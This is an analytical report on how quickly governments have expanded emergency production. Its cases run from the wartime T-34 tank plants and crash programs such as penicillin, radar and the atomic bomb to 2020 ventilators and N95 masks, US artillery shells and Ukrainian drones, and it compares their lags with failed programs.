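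The rest of the economy shrank to make room for arms production. Between the first and second halves of 1941, coal and electricity supplies fell by a third, steel by as much as half and machine tools by two-fifths. In 1942 total consumption was half its 1940 level. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely that year. Some factories evacuated in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers, and arms plants constantly risked running out of steel or power.

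Melnikov argues that this neglect also slowed tank production. Civilian firms could not make enough bearings, gears and electrical parts because the arms industry had taken their resources, so tank plants had to make those parts themselves. American tank plants mostly assembled parts from suppliers across the country. The archival study of the tank industry reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about Gorky, where output became steady only after a new director brought more of the work in-house. Both can be right, because making its own parts was sensible for a plant whose suppliers had failed, even though stronger suppliers would have served it better.

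### Planning and allied aid

Historians disagree about how far the evacuation followed a plan. Harrison calls it "inspired improvisation". Soviet war plans assumed that the army would stop an invader at the border, and under Stalin it had become dangerous to suggest otherwise, so nobody had prepared to move factories. Lennart Samuelson gives prewar planning more weight in *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*. He writes that planners had drawn up evacuation projects since the 1920s, and that records from Chelyabinsk show 329 enterprises restarting in the southern Urals, many more than historians had assumed. But he says that the disasters of 1941 went beyond anything in the plans, and that it is still an open question how much of the evacuation was planned and how much was improvised.

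Much of the disagreement disappears if the evacuation is considered separately from the places that received the factories. The government had built heavy industry in the Urals partly for military reasons, and had chosen Chelyabinsk for tanks a year before the invasion. There is much less evidence that anyone had planned which trains would carry which machines where. Mobilization planning gave the Gorky yard no useful help. The yard began without drawings or a list of the equipment it needed, both of which planners could have prepared in advance.

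Soviet accounts have to be read with care. Defects, desertion and prison labor were closed subjects for historians before the archives opened, according to Pustyrev's 2020 dissertation on tank production in the Gorky region, *История развертывания производства танка Т-34 на предприятиях Горьковской области*.

The importance of allied aid is also disputed. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Soviet economic planning during the war, wrote in 1947 that allied goods equaled only about 4 percent of domestic output. Harrison estimates that aid supplied about 5 percent of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1942 and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. Such averages understate the value of particular goods. The Soviet Union made hardly any jeeps or military trucks during the war and relied on imported ones, which left its own factories free to make tanks. It also received metals, fuel, food and industrial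 equipment.

The timing suggests that foreign aid did little to restart the factories. The first American tanks arrived in January 1942, after Nizhny Tagil had begun production, and Soviet tank output made its largest jump in 1942, when aid was still small. British tanks began arriving in late 1941 but took four months to reach the front in large numbers, because the army first had to equip new units with them. Of the 3,875 foreign tanks delivered by the end of 1942, only 2,530 had reached the front. Aid probably mattered more for keeping the economy going. Harrison judges that around the end of 1942 the war effort could not have lasted more than a few months longer, and credits the recovery to both the victories at Stalingrad and Kursk and growing aid.

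### The minimum time to restart

Four plants started making T-34s under orders whose dates are known, and they began with very different advantages.

| Plant | What it had at the start | Order | First T-34 | Time to first tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelyabinsk | A heavy-tank line; months of making T-34 parts | July 1942 | August 22, 1942 | 32 days |
| Uralmash, in Sverdlovsk | Months of making T-34 hulls and turrets | July 28, 1942 | September 15, 1942 | 49 days |
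| Plant 183, moved to Nizhny Tagil | Its own machines and a tenth of its workers | September 13, 1941 | December 1941 | About three months |
| Krasnoye Sormovo, in Gorky | A working shipyard, but no experience of the T-34 | July 1, 1941 | September 1941 | Two to three months |

The time a plant takes to finish its first tank is a poor guide to how soon it can produce in volume. The plants at Gorky and Nizhny Tagil took about equally long to finish their first, but Nizhny Tagil then needed only three or four more months to reach about 260 tanks a month, while Gorky needed about ten to reach 250. The Nizhny Tagil plant had lost most of its workers and moved 1,000 miles, but it had the right machines and some of the people who knew how to use them.

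At the fastest, a country can therefore probably move a complex production line and produce the first units in about three months, and return to the old rate in six or seven. This estimate assumes a finished design, machines that survive the journey, a building with power at the other end, and a government willing to accept bad products and great hardship. The Soviet factories would probably have recovered sooner if they had kept more of their workers, but they would still have needed time to unload, install and align the machines and to find new suppliers. A country that had to put up the building first would have needed much longer.

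## Ventilators, masks and shells: emergency production since 2020

The Defense Production Act is the nearest American equivalent today to the Soviet government's power to order a shipyard to build tanks. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and later extended it to natural disasters and other emergencies. Officials used it in 2020 for ventilators, masks and vaccine supplies, and orders in 2026 applied it to electric power and grids.

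### What the Act allows

GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) describes three sets of powers.

- Priority orders: an agency can put a rating on a contract, and the company must then fill it before unrated orders if it cannot meet every delivery date. The government can also tell companies to reserve capacity, divert materials or limit their use of something scarce.
- Financing of capacity: the government can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to purchase to firms that expand production in the United States.
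- Voluntary agreements: competing firms can plan together with limited protection from antitrust law.

If a factory that can make 100 machines a month owes hospitals 100 and then receives a rated order for 60, the hospitals get 40 that month and total output is still 100. A rated order raises output only if it frees a part that the factory was waiting for. The financing powers can pay for new capacity, which then has to be built.

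### Ventilators

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe unaided. In March 2020 federal officials feared that the national stockpile would run out of them, and most ventilator plants made only tens of units a week, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*. The government placed nine priority orders for 180,906 ventilators, at a cost of $2.34 billion. Nearly 80,000 of them were to come from two partnerships between medical companies and carmakers, whose plants had spare capacity.

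| | General Motors and Ventec | Ford and General Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Ventec's critical care ventilator | A simpler machine licensed from Airon, a small Florida company |
| Plant | A converted car electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana | A converted car parts plant near Detroit |
| Contract | $489.4 million for 30,000 | $336 million for 50,000 |
| Cost per machine | About $16,300 | About $6,700 |
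| Start | First deliveries in mid-April 2020 | Production planned for the week of April 20 |
| Deadline | End of August | Mid-July |
| Finished | August 31 | By the start of September |

General Motors and Ventec first spoke on March 17 and 18, according to General Motors (2020). General Motors found sources for hundreds of parts in little more than a week, according to IndyCar's *GM Shifts to Production of Vital Medical Supplies with Ingenuity, Innovation* (2020). The partners delivered their first ventilators a month after the first call and the last of the 30,000 after five and a half months. Ventec supplied a finished design, and General Motors supplied purchasing staff who already dealt with hundreds of parts makers.

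Ford started from an even smaller base. Airon, whose design it used, made three ventilators a day, and Ford planned to make 7,200 a week with 500 workers on three shifts, according to Police Magazine. The US drug regulator had already cleared the design, which saved Ford most of the work of getting a new machine approved. Ford expected to finish all 50,000 by July 4. In August it had assembled about 47,000, and finished roughly seven weeks after the contract's deadline. By then nobody was waiting for the machines, so Ford may have had little reason to hurry.

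The first wave of American deaths peaked in April. The two partnerships planned to make about 2,100 ventilators by the end of that month, less than 3 percent of their orders. Meanwhile, doctors were moving away from invasive ventilation, which requires a tube in the windpipe. White reported for Reuters that in August the government had 108,000 ventilators in its stockpile and 12,000 deployed in hospitals. The health department cut two of its contracts because demand had fallen.

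President Trump wanted more than 130,000 ventilators by the end of 2020. Officials told GAO that nearly all of the roughly 181,000 on order had arrived by September, so the program probably met his target months early, but the need had already passed. More machines in April would also have been of limited use without more staff, because each ventilated patient needs specially trained nurses and respiratory therapists.

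### Masks

N95 respirators are close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 percent of fine test particles. They cost far less than ventilators, but the United States took longer to make enough of them.

The mask's filter is a layer of meltblown fabric. Machines blow melted plastic through tiny holes to form a web of very fine fibers, then give the fibers an electric charge that attracts particles. Few companies build these machines, and in early 2020 a new line took about half a year to make and install. Machines that cut and weld the masks were easier to get, so the supply of filter fabric often limited how much mask makers could expand.

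In March 2020 federal health officials estimated that the United States could need up to 3.5 billion respirators in a severe, year-long pandemic, or almost 300 million a month. 3M, the largest American producer, had been making about 22 million a month in the country. It was making about 50 million a month by June and 95 million by the end of October. The early increase came quickly because 3M had kept spare production lines for emergencies since the SARS outbreak of 2003, but later increases depended on new equipment.

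The government placed priority orders for about 889 million N95 and similar respirators. In early September 2020, states and local governments were still waiting for 2.7 million medical N95s. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did not expect supply to catch up with demand until January 2021, ten months after the president first delegated powers under the Defense Production Act. Masks and medical gloves were still short in November, according to a GAO podcast (2020).

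Federal agencies also paid to expand production. The figures below are what GAO reported at the end of September 2020.

| Product | Federal money | Expected extra output by January 2021 | Expected extra output a year at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | $278.7 million | 450 million | 822 million |
| Filter fabric for N95s | Part of $18.2 million for all filter fabric | Enough for 637 million | Enough for about 2 billion |
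| Surgical masks | $3.5 million | None | 100 million |

All of these awards went to companies that already made the products in the United States. Even so, only six of the 18 medical supply projects, which also covered items such as test kits and syringes, were due to finish by the end of 2020. The other 12 were due between January and November 2021, too late to help much in the winter wave.

The government spent about a fifteenth as much on filter fabric awards as on respirator awards, so a few spare fabric lines bought before the pandemic would have been cheap insurance. But nobody had a reason to own them, because a line that stands idle between pandemics is not profitable. A defense official told GAO that companies proposed expansions that could meet the emergency and still be profitable over a longer period.

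The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health also had to test and approve each model from a new producer, and hospitals had to check that a new model fitted each worker's face. Imports avoided the wait for new American factories. FEMA began an airlift on March 29, 2020, that cut shipping times from weeks to days, but many other countries were trying to buy the same supplies.

### What the Act added

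Compulsion seems to have done little to start ventilator production at General Motors. On March 27, 2020, the president directed the health department to use the Act to make the company build ventilators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*. By then General Motors and Ventec had been working together for nine days. Domonoske's *GM Will Build 30,000 Ventilators For U.S. Government Under Defense Production Act* reports that the company had said it would mass-produce ventilators with or without an order. The contract followed on April 8, about a week before the first deliveries.

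The Act probably helped more with parts. Rated contracts gave manufacturers priority over their suppliers' other customers, which the health secretary, Alex Azar, cited as a reason for using them. Ventilator makers all needed similar components at the same time, so priority may have saved weeks. But much of the benefit came from making other buyers wait longer, as it did when vaccine makers received priority.

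The government also bought tens of thousands of ventilators that no hospital would have ordered in advance, which gave carmakers a reason to convert plants. An ordinary contract could have done this too. The price was not unusual, since General Motors charged about $16,300 for each ventilator and a distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs $16,800 for the same device a year earlier, according to Today's Medical Developments' *GM wins $489 million ventilator contract*.

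GAO could not say how much time the Act saved. The federal contract database had no field showing which contracts were rated for Covid-19, so even the agencies had trouble judging the results. By September 2020, GAO had documented 43 uses of the Act and similar powers, worth about $3.9 billion. A later review counted more than 100, according to HSToday, and Congress made at least $11 billion available for such purposes through September 2025, according to GAO.

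Critics object mainly to how widely presidents use the law. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. The 2020 spending partly supports his argument. Congress gave the Defense Department $1 billion for purchases under the Act in response to Covid-19. The department planned to spend $213 million of it on medical supplies and $687 million on financially troubled defense suppliers in industries such as aviation and shipbuilding. The money for defense suppliers may have kept useful firms alive, but it did not make masks arrive sooner.

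Better preparation might have made the Act more useful. In 2008 GAO recommended that several departments consider approving programs and rating contracts before an emergency for items they were likely to need. Agencies later said they had procedures or were assessing them. In 2020 officials still had to set up new offices to review requests, and they handled ventilators separately through presidential memoranda. FEMA did not set up a voluntary agreement for medical supplies until August, when the carmakers had nearly finished their contracts.

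### Artillery shells

The United States was making 155 mm shells, the standard round for NATO howitzers, long before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but expanding their production has taken far longer than making 80,000 ventilators.

One factory forges the shell's steel body, and another fills it with explosive and packs it. Crews also need a separate propellant charge to fire it. The number of usable rounds cannot exceed the smallest of these three supplies.

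Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army made about 14,000 shells a month. It then sent Ukraine more than 3 million, equal to about 18 years of output at that rate. The Army set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025 and spent $4.5 billion on production between the invasion and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). In March 2026, four years after the invasion, it made about 36,000, which is 2.6 times the starting rate and a little over a third of the target.

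Official counts of monthly 155mm shell production disagree. The Army reported 40,000 in mid-2024 and the same number a year later, according to *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo 2025). In February 2026 the Army's head of acquisition gave a figure of 56,000 (Breaking Defense 2026). The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigated the program, gave 36,000, which is probably the safest figure. Officials who gave higher numbers may have been counting capacity or shell bodies.

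Output of shell bodies is available plant by plant in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Plant | Planned shell bodies a month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

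The inspector general called the metal shell bodies the limiting factor in reaching 100,000 rounds, according to Army Times (2026). But in March the plants made about 10,000 more bodies than the Army made finished rounds, so either some bodies went elsewhere or a later step was also holding up production.

Propellant may be one of the limits on shell production. The Army's ammunition chief said in 2025 that propelling charges had quickly become the limit as output rose, because the country imports a key ingredient, high-grade nitrocellulose. The Army went back to making an older type of ammunition when the newer one was late, according to Breaking Defense (2025). An Army official had already said in May 2024 that explosives and propellants were slow to get into production (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*).

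### The plant that made nothing

The Mesquite plant accounts for nearly half of the gap in finished rounds. The Army ordered it in November 2022, paid $469 million for it and opened it in May 2024. By March 2026 it had made no shell bodies that met the contract's specifications.

The $500 million plant produced no 155mm shell parts because of a shortcut meant to save time. The contractor, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, proposed to buy equipment for an older shell, the M107, and adapt it to make the slightly longer and heavier M795. The equipment was already available, and officials expected adapting it to be faster than ordering new machines. They knew the process was unproven and called the plan "high-risk, high-reward", according to Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. The contractor missed its first milestones within seven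 months. It now plans to replace the equipment and invest $200 million of its own money.

Taking that risk was reasonable in 2022, when Ukraine was firing shells much faster than the West could make them. The mistake was relying on the gamble for 30 percent of planned output without a second source. The Manhattan Project's managers also skipped pilot plants, but they paid for several routes to bomb material at once. The Army gave the Mesquite work to the company that already ran the Scranton plant, without competition, and as late as March 2026 it had no plan to replace the missing shells.

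The Army has since made a plan to reach its target of 100,000 shell bodies a month. It expects the three plants other than Mesquite to reach 71,000 a month by September 2026. Mesquite is to make 20,000, and new suppliers are to make another 9,000 by December 2028. Even if the plan works, the Army would reach its target more than three years late. The inspector general doubts that it will work, because the Army has not explained how Mesquite will start producing.

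Factories for filling shells are further along. The Army is modernizing a plant in Iowa and has opened new ones in Kansas and Arkansas. It expects them to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it plans for fewer than 100,000 shell bodies a month at that point.

Shell production has had less money and political priority than the wartime programs did, so the delay is longer than it would have been under a crash program. Peck (2026) reported in November, in *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*, that GAO had found no overall plan linking munitions output and funding to what the military needs. Even a country at war can be slow, though. Harrison notes that American factories made only 10 percent of the artillery and tanks that US forces used in the First World War.

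### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine expanded its output of small drones much faster. Many of these are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target using a video feed. Volunteers and small firms began assembling them in workshops and apartments from hobbyist motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards, most of them Chinese.

In December 2023 President Zelensky set a goal of a million drones a year. Ukrainian officials said that the country made more than two million in 2024. In July 2026 Zelensky said that output had reached 10 million a year, or about 830,000 a month, and would rise to 20 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

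No outside body has audited these figures, and Ukraine has a reason to overstate them, since it is asking its allies to pay for the next increase. Officials say they could make 20 million drones a year with enough foreign money, according to Novinky's *Vyrobíme 20 milionů dronů ročně, když spojenci pomohou, slibují Ukrajinci* (2026). If so, funding is now the main limit on production, which was not true of American shells or masks. The growth is probably real even if the total is too high, because drones now cause a large share of the losses on both sides.

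A drone workshop needs benches, soldering irons and people who can learn the job in days or weeks, so production can grow by adding workshops. Mistakes also do less harm than in shell production, because a badly made drone usually fails to reach its target, while a badly made shell can burst in the gun and kill the crew. Ukrainian units accept new models quickly and send back complaints, and makers change the design when Russian jamming defeats it.

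A drone cannot fully replace a shell because it carries a smaller charge, and bad weather and jamming can stop it. Each first-person-view drone also needs a trained pilot while it flies. Harrison writes that even the US military's larger uncrewed aircraft need as many people as crewed ones. The workshops also depend on Chinese parts, so China could slow production by restricting exports.

### Quick cases and slow ones

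The times below start at the main decision to expand production and end when output neared the planned scale. They are rough because the programs had different goals.

| Product | Decision | Planned scale | Time | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilators from carmakers | March 2020 | 80,000 machines by the end of August 2020 | About five months | Finding parts, training assembly workers |
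| Ukrainian drones | December 2023 | A million a year, in 2024 | About a year | Parts and money |
| N95 respirators | March 2020 | Supply equal to demand, in January 2021 at the earliest | Ten months or more | Filter fabric machines, approval of new models |
| 155 mm shells | Late 2022 | 100,000 a month, in December 2028 on the Army's plan | About six years | Forging equipment, propellant |

Complexity does not explain the difference, since ventilators and drones are far more complicated than masks and shells. Carmakers and drone workshops mostly assembled parts that other firms already knew how to make. Shells and filter fabric depend on special machines that turn raw material into a precise product, and few companies build these machines. A government can hire assembly workers in weeks, but it has to wait for a forging press to be delivered.

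A proven production process seems to have mattered more than similarity between the old and new products. American tank and jeep production in the 1940s suggested that a factory moves fastest when the new product resembles the old one, but resemblance was not enough at Mesquite. The M107 and the M795 are nearly the same shell, yet equipment for one could not make the other to specification. General Motors had never built a ventilator, but it worked from a proven design with the company that owned it.

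The quick programs also had to meet an easier standard. The government could count its ventilators as delivered even though most of them went into storage, and hospitals never had to use all 80,000 at once. Army inspectors, by contrast, rejected all the shell bodies that Mesquite made. If the Army had accepted substandard shells, as the Red Army accepted unfinished tanks in 1941, it would have had more of them much sooner, but at a risk to its gun crews that no one would accept in peacetime.

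## The lags that remained, compared

Governments took between five months and almost five years to get from the decision to mobilize to mass deployment, except in the slow buildup of artillery shells. The table lists new inventions first, then known designs, which engineers had demonstrated before the emergency began. For known designs, mass deployment means the point at which output neared the planned scale, because few records show when use neared that scale. Their lags look somewhat too short because they leave out some of the time for shipping and training.

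| Program | New invention? | Working demonstration | Decision to mobilize | First use or delivery | Mass deployment | Months from demonstration | Months from decision | What set the pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccines, US | Yes | Nov 2020 | May 2020 | Dec 2020 | Apr 2021 | 5 | 11 | Trial results, then factory output |
| Penicillin | Yes | May 1940 | 1943 | 1943 | Jun 1944 | 49 | About 12 | Better molds, deep tanks |
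| Microwave gun-laying radar | Yes | Feb 1940 | Apr 1942 | Feb 1944 | Aug 1944 | 54 | 28 | Engineering for production, crew training |
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Jul 1945 | Dec 1941 | Aug 1945 | Aug 1945 | Under 1 | 44 | Plants for bomb material |
| Chain Home radar | Yes | Feb 1935 | Dec 1935 | Sep 1939 | Aug 1940 | 66 | 56 | Control procedures, training |
| Ventilators from carmakers | No | Earlier | Mar 2020 | Apr 2020 | Aug 2020 | – | 5 | Finding parts |
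| T-34 tanks, evacuated Plant 183 | No | Earlier | Sep 1941 | Dec 1941 | Mar–Apr 1942 | – | 6–7 | Reinstalling machines, replacing workers |
| N95 respirators | No | Earlier | Mar 2020 | In use already | Jan 2021 at the earliest | – | 10 or more | Filter fabric machines |
| Jeeps | No | 1940 | Jul 1941 | 1941 | First half of 1942 | – | Under 12 | Special axles |
| Ukrainian drones | No | Earlier | Dec 2023 | In use already | 2024 | – | About 12 | Parts and money |
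| US tanks | No | Earlier | Mid-1940 | 1941 | Early 1942 | – | About 18 | Tooling, alloy steel |
| Synthetic rubber | No | Earlier | Early 1942 | 1942 | Early 1944 | – | About 24 | Plants for raw chemicals |
| Liberty ships | No | Earlier | Jan 1941 | Dec 1941 | Mar 1943 | – | 26 | New shipyards, practice |
| 155 mm shells, US | No | Earlier | Late 2022 | In use already | Dec 2028, planned | – | About 72 | Forging equipment, propellant |

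### The shortest lags

Covid-19 vaccines had the shortest lag of the new inventions compared here, at 11 months from the decision to mobilize. Thanks to years of earlier research, the vaccine program began closer to a finished product than the others did. Penicillin took 30 months from the companies' meeting of December 1941, close to the 28 months for microwave radar. It looks almost as fast as the vaccines only if the count starts in 1943.

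About two and a half years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag for a new drug or device that needs its own production process. The atomic bomb took more than a year longer because the United States also had to create an industry to make its materials.

The shortest lag for a known design was five months, the time carmakers took to make 80,000 ventilators in existing factories. The evacuated Soviet tank plant took six or seven months to regain its previous production rate. Known designs that needed new plants took 18 to 26 months.

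With penicillin counted at 30 months, the median is 30 months for the new inventions and about 12 for the known designs. But the groups overlap a good deal. Americans had a new vaccine 11 months after the decision, while the much simpler Liberty ship took 26. The need for specialized production facilities seems to have added about as much time as novelty did.

These figures are the fastest times on record, but the true minimum could be shorter because none of these programs ran as fast as possible at every stage. For example, an earlier commitment might have brought penicillin to the armies a year or more sooner.

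### Which delays recur

Building and equipping plants was the final bottleneck in at least eight of the 14 programs, including penicillin, the atomic bomb, synthetic rubber and shells. Money sped up construction in all of them, but builders still had to wait for machine tools, filter machines or forging presses that few firms made.

Biological and physical waits, such as the vaccine trials, the search for a better penicillin mold and the first tests of reactor-made plutonium, mattered mainly for new inventions. They were hard to plan around because their length was less predictable than the time needed to build a factory. In 1941, for example, nobody knew when a better mold would turn up.

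Training was the main delay only for radar. Gross and Sampat point out that the armed forces could fit the bomb and new medicines into existing practice fairly easily, while radar needed a trained corps of operators and changes in strategy. They also describe radar development as mostly sequential, because each set improved on the last, whereas the stages of the bomb and penicillin programs overlapped more. With less overlap, engineering and training added more to radar's total time.

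Distribution was rarely the main source of delay, perhaps partly because most of these products went to armies, whose commanders can order troops to use a new drug. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) contrasts this with American states and a fragmented health system, which had trouble giving out vaccines at first. Civilian programs may therefore face a longer final stage than the table suggests.

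Much of the total lag came before any government had committed itself. For microwave radar, 26 of the 54 months passed before anyone placed a large order. For the atomic bomb, 36 of the 80 months between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima passed before Roosevelt's instruction of December 1941. Scientists needed some of that time for research, so an earlier decision would not have saved all of it, but it would probably have saved more time than extra money did later.

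### How much time the programs saved

The best peacetime baselines end at first use or approval, so a fair comparison must end there too. The table uses GAO's average of 132 months for major US weapons and the mumps vaccine's 48 months.

| Program | Interval | Months taken | Peacetime baseline in months | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain Home radar | Funding to working system | 45 | 132 | 2.9 |
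| Atomic bomb | Roosevelt's instruction to first use | 44 | 132 | 3.0 |
| Microwave gun-laying radar | Proposal to first combat | 40 | 132 | 3.3 |
| Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine | Gene sequence to authorization | 11 | 48 | 4.4 |

On these figures, the crash programs were roughly three to four and a half times as fast. The weapons baseline is weak, however, because it comes from recent programs, whose aircraft and missiles are far more complicated than a 1940s radar set. If a peacetime radar of the 1940s would have taken half as long as a modern weapon, or 66 months, the three wartime weapons were only about one and a half times as fast, and the saving falls from around seven and a half years to about two. Chain Home also had a small budget for most of its life, so its ratio is poor evidence of what unlimited money can do.

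The mumps vaccine is a closer match, but it is a single case, and it was the fastest in peacetime. The Covid-19 program would look even faster compared with an ordinary vaccine.

Some inventions might never have been deployed without an emergency. Companies tested SARS vaccines in people, but they stopped work after the epidemic ended in 2003 and never licensed one. It is also hard to imagine a company building an atomic bomb. When a government pays for a product that nobody would otherwise have finished, there is no peacetime date from which to calculate the months saved. The ratios in the table therefore describe the speed of the programs better than they describe the time saved.

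Comparing countries at the same date avoids some of these problems. American pharmacies began ordinary sales of penicillin 15 months before British ones, although British scientists had developed the drug. But the United States had more spare industrial capacity and was not being bombed, so its program cannot be credited with the whole 15 months.

### Programs that failed or came too late

People remember crash programs that worked, so a list of famous cases will make such programs look faster and safer than they are. Gross and Sampat (2025) complain in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* that calls for directed research often rely on a few successes, such as the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

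Officials also chose among projects before work began. Vannevar Bush ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because he thought it was more likely to be ready during the war. The American programs that finished in time were therefore partly those that had looked likely to finish in time.

The programs below failed, came too late or lost their purpose.

| Program | Working demonstration | Decision | First use | Outcome |
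|---|---|---|---|---|
| German V-2 rocket | October 1942 | December 1942 | September 1944 | Germany fired about 3,000, with little effect on the war |
| German Me 262 jet fighter | July 1942 | Mid-1943 | July 1944 | Germany built about 1,400, and most never saw combat |
| Japanese Kikka jet | August 7, 1945 | September 1944 | None | Japan surrendered eight days after the first flight |
| Japanese atomic research | None | Early 1940s | None | Scientists never enriched a useful amount of uranium |
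| US war on cancer | None | December 1971 | None as a single invention | The cancer death rate rose until 1991 |
| US swine flu vaccination | Known method | March 1976 | October 1976 | Officials stopped it that December, and no pandemic came |

The German weapons reached first use about twice as fast as the American gun-laying radar. The V-2 took 23 months from its first successful launch and the Me 262 took 24 months from its first flight on jet power, while the radar took 48 months from the first magnetron to its first combat use.

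The V-2 failed because it was a poor weapon. It carried about a ton of explosive and could hit nothing much smaller than a city. Germany built it with concentration camp prisoners, thousands of whom died. The Me 262 was a good aircraft, but Germany could not supply what it needed. Engine makers lacked nickel and chromium for heat-resistant parts, so an engine often lasted only 10 to 25 hours. By the time the aircraft arrived in numbers, the air force was also short of fuel and trained pilots.

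Japan started much later or with far fewer resources. The Kikka first flew only 11 months after the navy requested it, but the navy made that request less than a year before the surrender. The army's atomic project, under the physicist Yoshio Nishina, relied on thermal diffusion, which the Americans used only as a first step in enrichment. An air raid destroyed his apparatus in April 1945.

The war on cancer failed in a different way, because cancer is many diseases and for most of them nobody had a treatment that worked well enough to deploy. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled within about five years. Some supporters had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. Cancer death rates, adjusted for the aging of the population, have fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer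 people smoke. Research paid for in the 1970s probably contributed, but decades later than its supporters had promised.

The 1976 swine flu program produced a vaccine quickly, but the speed was wasted because the virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix, New Jersey, the Army base where soldiers had caught it. President Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate every American. Companies used their ordinary method of making flu vaccine, and the first people received it about six months later. More than 40 million had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the program after reports of a rare paralysis.

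### What the failures change

The failed programs don't change the estimates of the shortest lags, because a program that never finished is not evidence that another could have gone faster. But counting them lowers the estimated odds that a new program will match those lags.

Five new inventions in the main table reached mass deployment. Two American wartime projects did not do so in time. Chemists synthesized penicillin only in 1957, and the malaria drug chloroquine arrived after the fighting. Adding those two, the German and Japanese weapons, and the war on cancer makes five successes out of 12. The median program therefore has no measurable lag, because it never reached mass deployment in time. All 12 cases were picked by hand, so this count does not estimate the failure rate.

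Vaccines provide a somewhat better sample. Gross and Sampat's 2025 paper cites research showing that American wartime work helped produce new or improved vaccines for 10 of the 28 diseases that vaccines were found to prevent during the 20th century. The 28 exclude diseases for which nobody found a vaccine, which makes the success rate look higher, but they also include some that wartime researchers may not have worked on.

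Gross and Sampat call the results of the wartime medical program mixed, but its combined effect may have been large. American military deaths from disease slightly outnumbered deaths from injury in the First World War but equaled 7 percent of them in the Second. Research does not explain the whole decline, because the influenza pandemic of 1918 raised the earlier figure.

Starting with a working demonstration seems to matter a great deal. Chain Home, microwave radar, penicillin, the V-2 and the Me 262 all began with one, and all five reached operational use, though only three met most of the need. Of the seven programs that began without one, only the atomic bomb and the Covid-19 vaccines succeeded, and both rested on unusually strong earlier science. The lags in the main table are therefore a fair guide only for inventions that already work.

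Suppose each attempt takes 30 months and has a 40 percent chance of success. Somebody who studies only the successes would expect to wait 30 months. If the government starts a new attempt only after the last one fails, it needs 2.5 attempts on average, which take 75 months. Running three independent attempts at once cuts the average wait to about 38 months, at a higher cost. So counting the failures strengthens the case for parallel development, provided the attempts do not share a flaw.

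American lags are close to a best case, even for programs that succeed. Hacker argues that the American buildup depended on years of warning before the most demanding campaigns, a homeland mostly safe from attack, ample raw materials and the world's largest reserve of industry to convert to war production. Germany, by contrast, had to move V-2 production underground after British bombers attacked its rocket center. Hacker expects a mobilization today to take much more time and effort than the American buildup did.

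### Work that crash programs displaced

A crash program takes scientists, equipment and patients from other work, so delays elsewhere may offset some of the months it saves. Gross and Sampat note that a crisis can interrupt experiments, spoil specimens and stop new projects from starting. James Conant wrote that advances in pure science "for the most part were suspended" during the war. The patent office also ordered some inventors to keep their work secret, which stopped others from building on it.

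Gross and Sampat think researchers probably abandoned some lines of work, though it is difficult to know what they would have invented without the war. The wartime research agency tried to limit the damage by paying scientists to work in their own universities. Diverting scientists from their other work was probably a greater loss than the money spent, since the medical program cost only about $400 million in 2024 dollars.

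Gross and Sampat's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (NBER, 2025) matches 590 wartime medical contracts to subjects in 5.5 million scientific papers published between 1930 and 1970. It then compares subjects that received a contract with those that did not. The funded subjects that had been little studied before the war gained most. Their publications rose by close to 100 percent relative to subjects without contracts by the early 1950s and were still up by about 60 percent in 1970. Well-established funded subjects gained about 40 percent at their peak in 1946 and then lost most of it.

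This comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from diverting work from other subjects. If a funded and an unfunded subject both start at 100 papers, the gap is 50 whether the funded one rises to 150 and the other stays at 100, or the funded one rises to 125 and the other falls to 75. Total medical publication grew rapidly after 1945, and the wartime funding also helped subjects close to those it paid for, which suggests that diversion did not account for most of the long-run gain. But neither fact is much evidence of what science lost between 1941 and 1945.

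*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) found that wartime research also turned American innovation toward the technologies the government had funded, for decades after the war. The change may have been worthwhile, but it left fields without a military use with a smaller share of later work.

Covid-19 offers more direct evidence. The economist Agarwal reports that researchers worldwide started less than 2 percent fewer trials for other diseases in 2020 than in 2019, while the total number of new trials rose by nearly 40 percent. Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé had earlier estimated the fall in other trials at 5 percent. Either figure suggests that the research system met the emergency more by growing than by diverting effort from other diseases.

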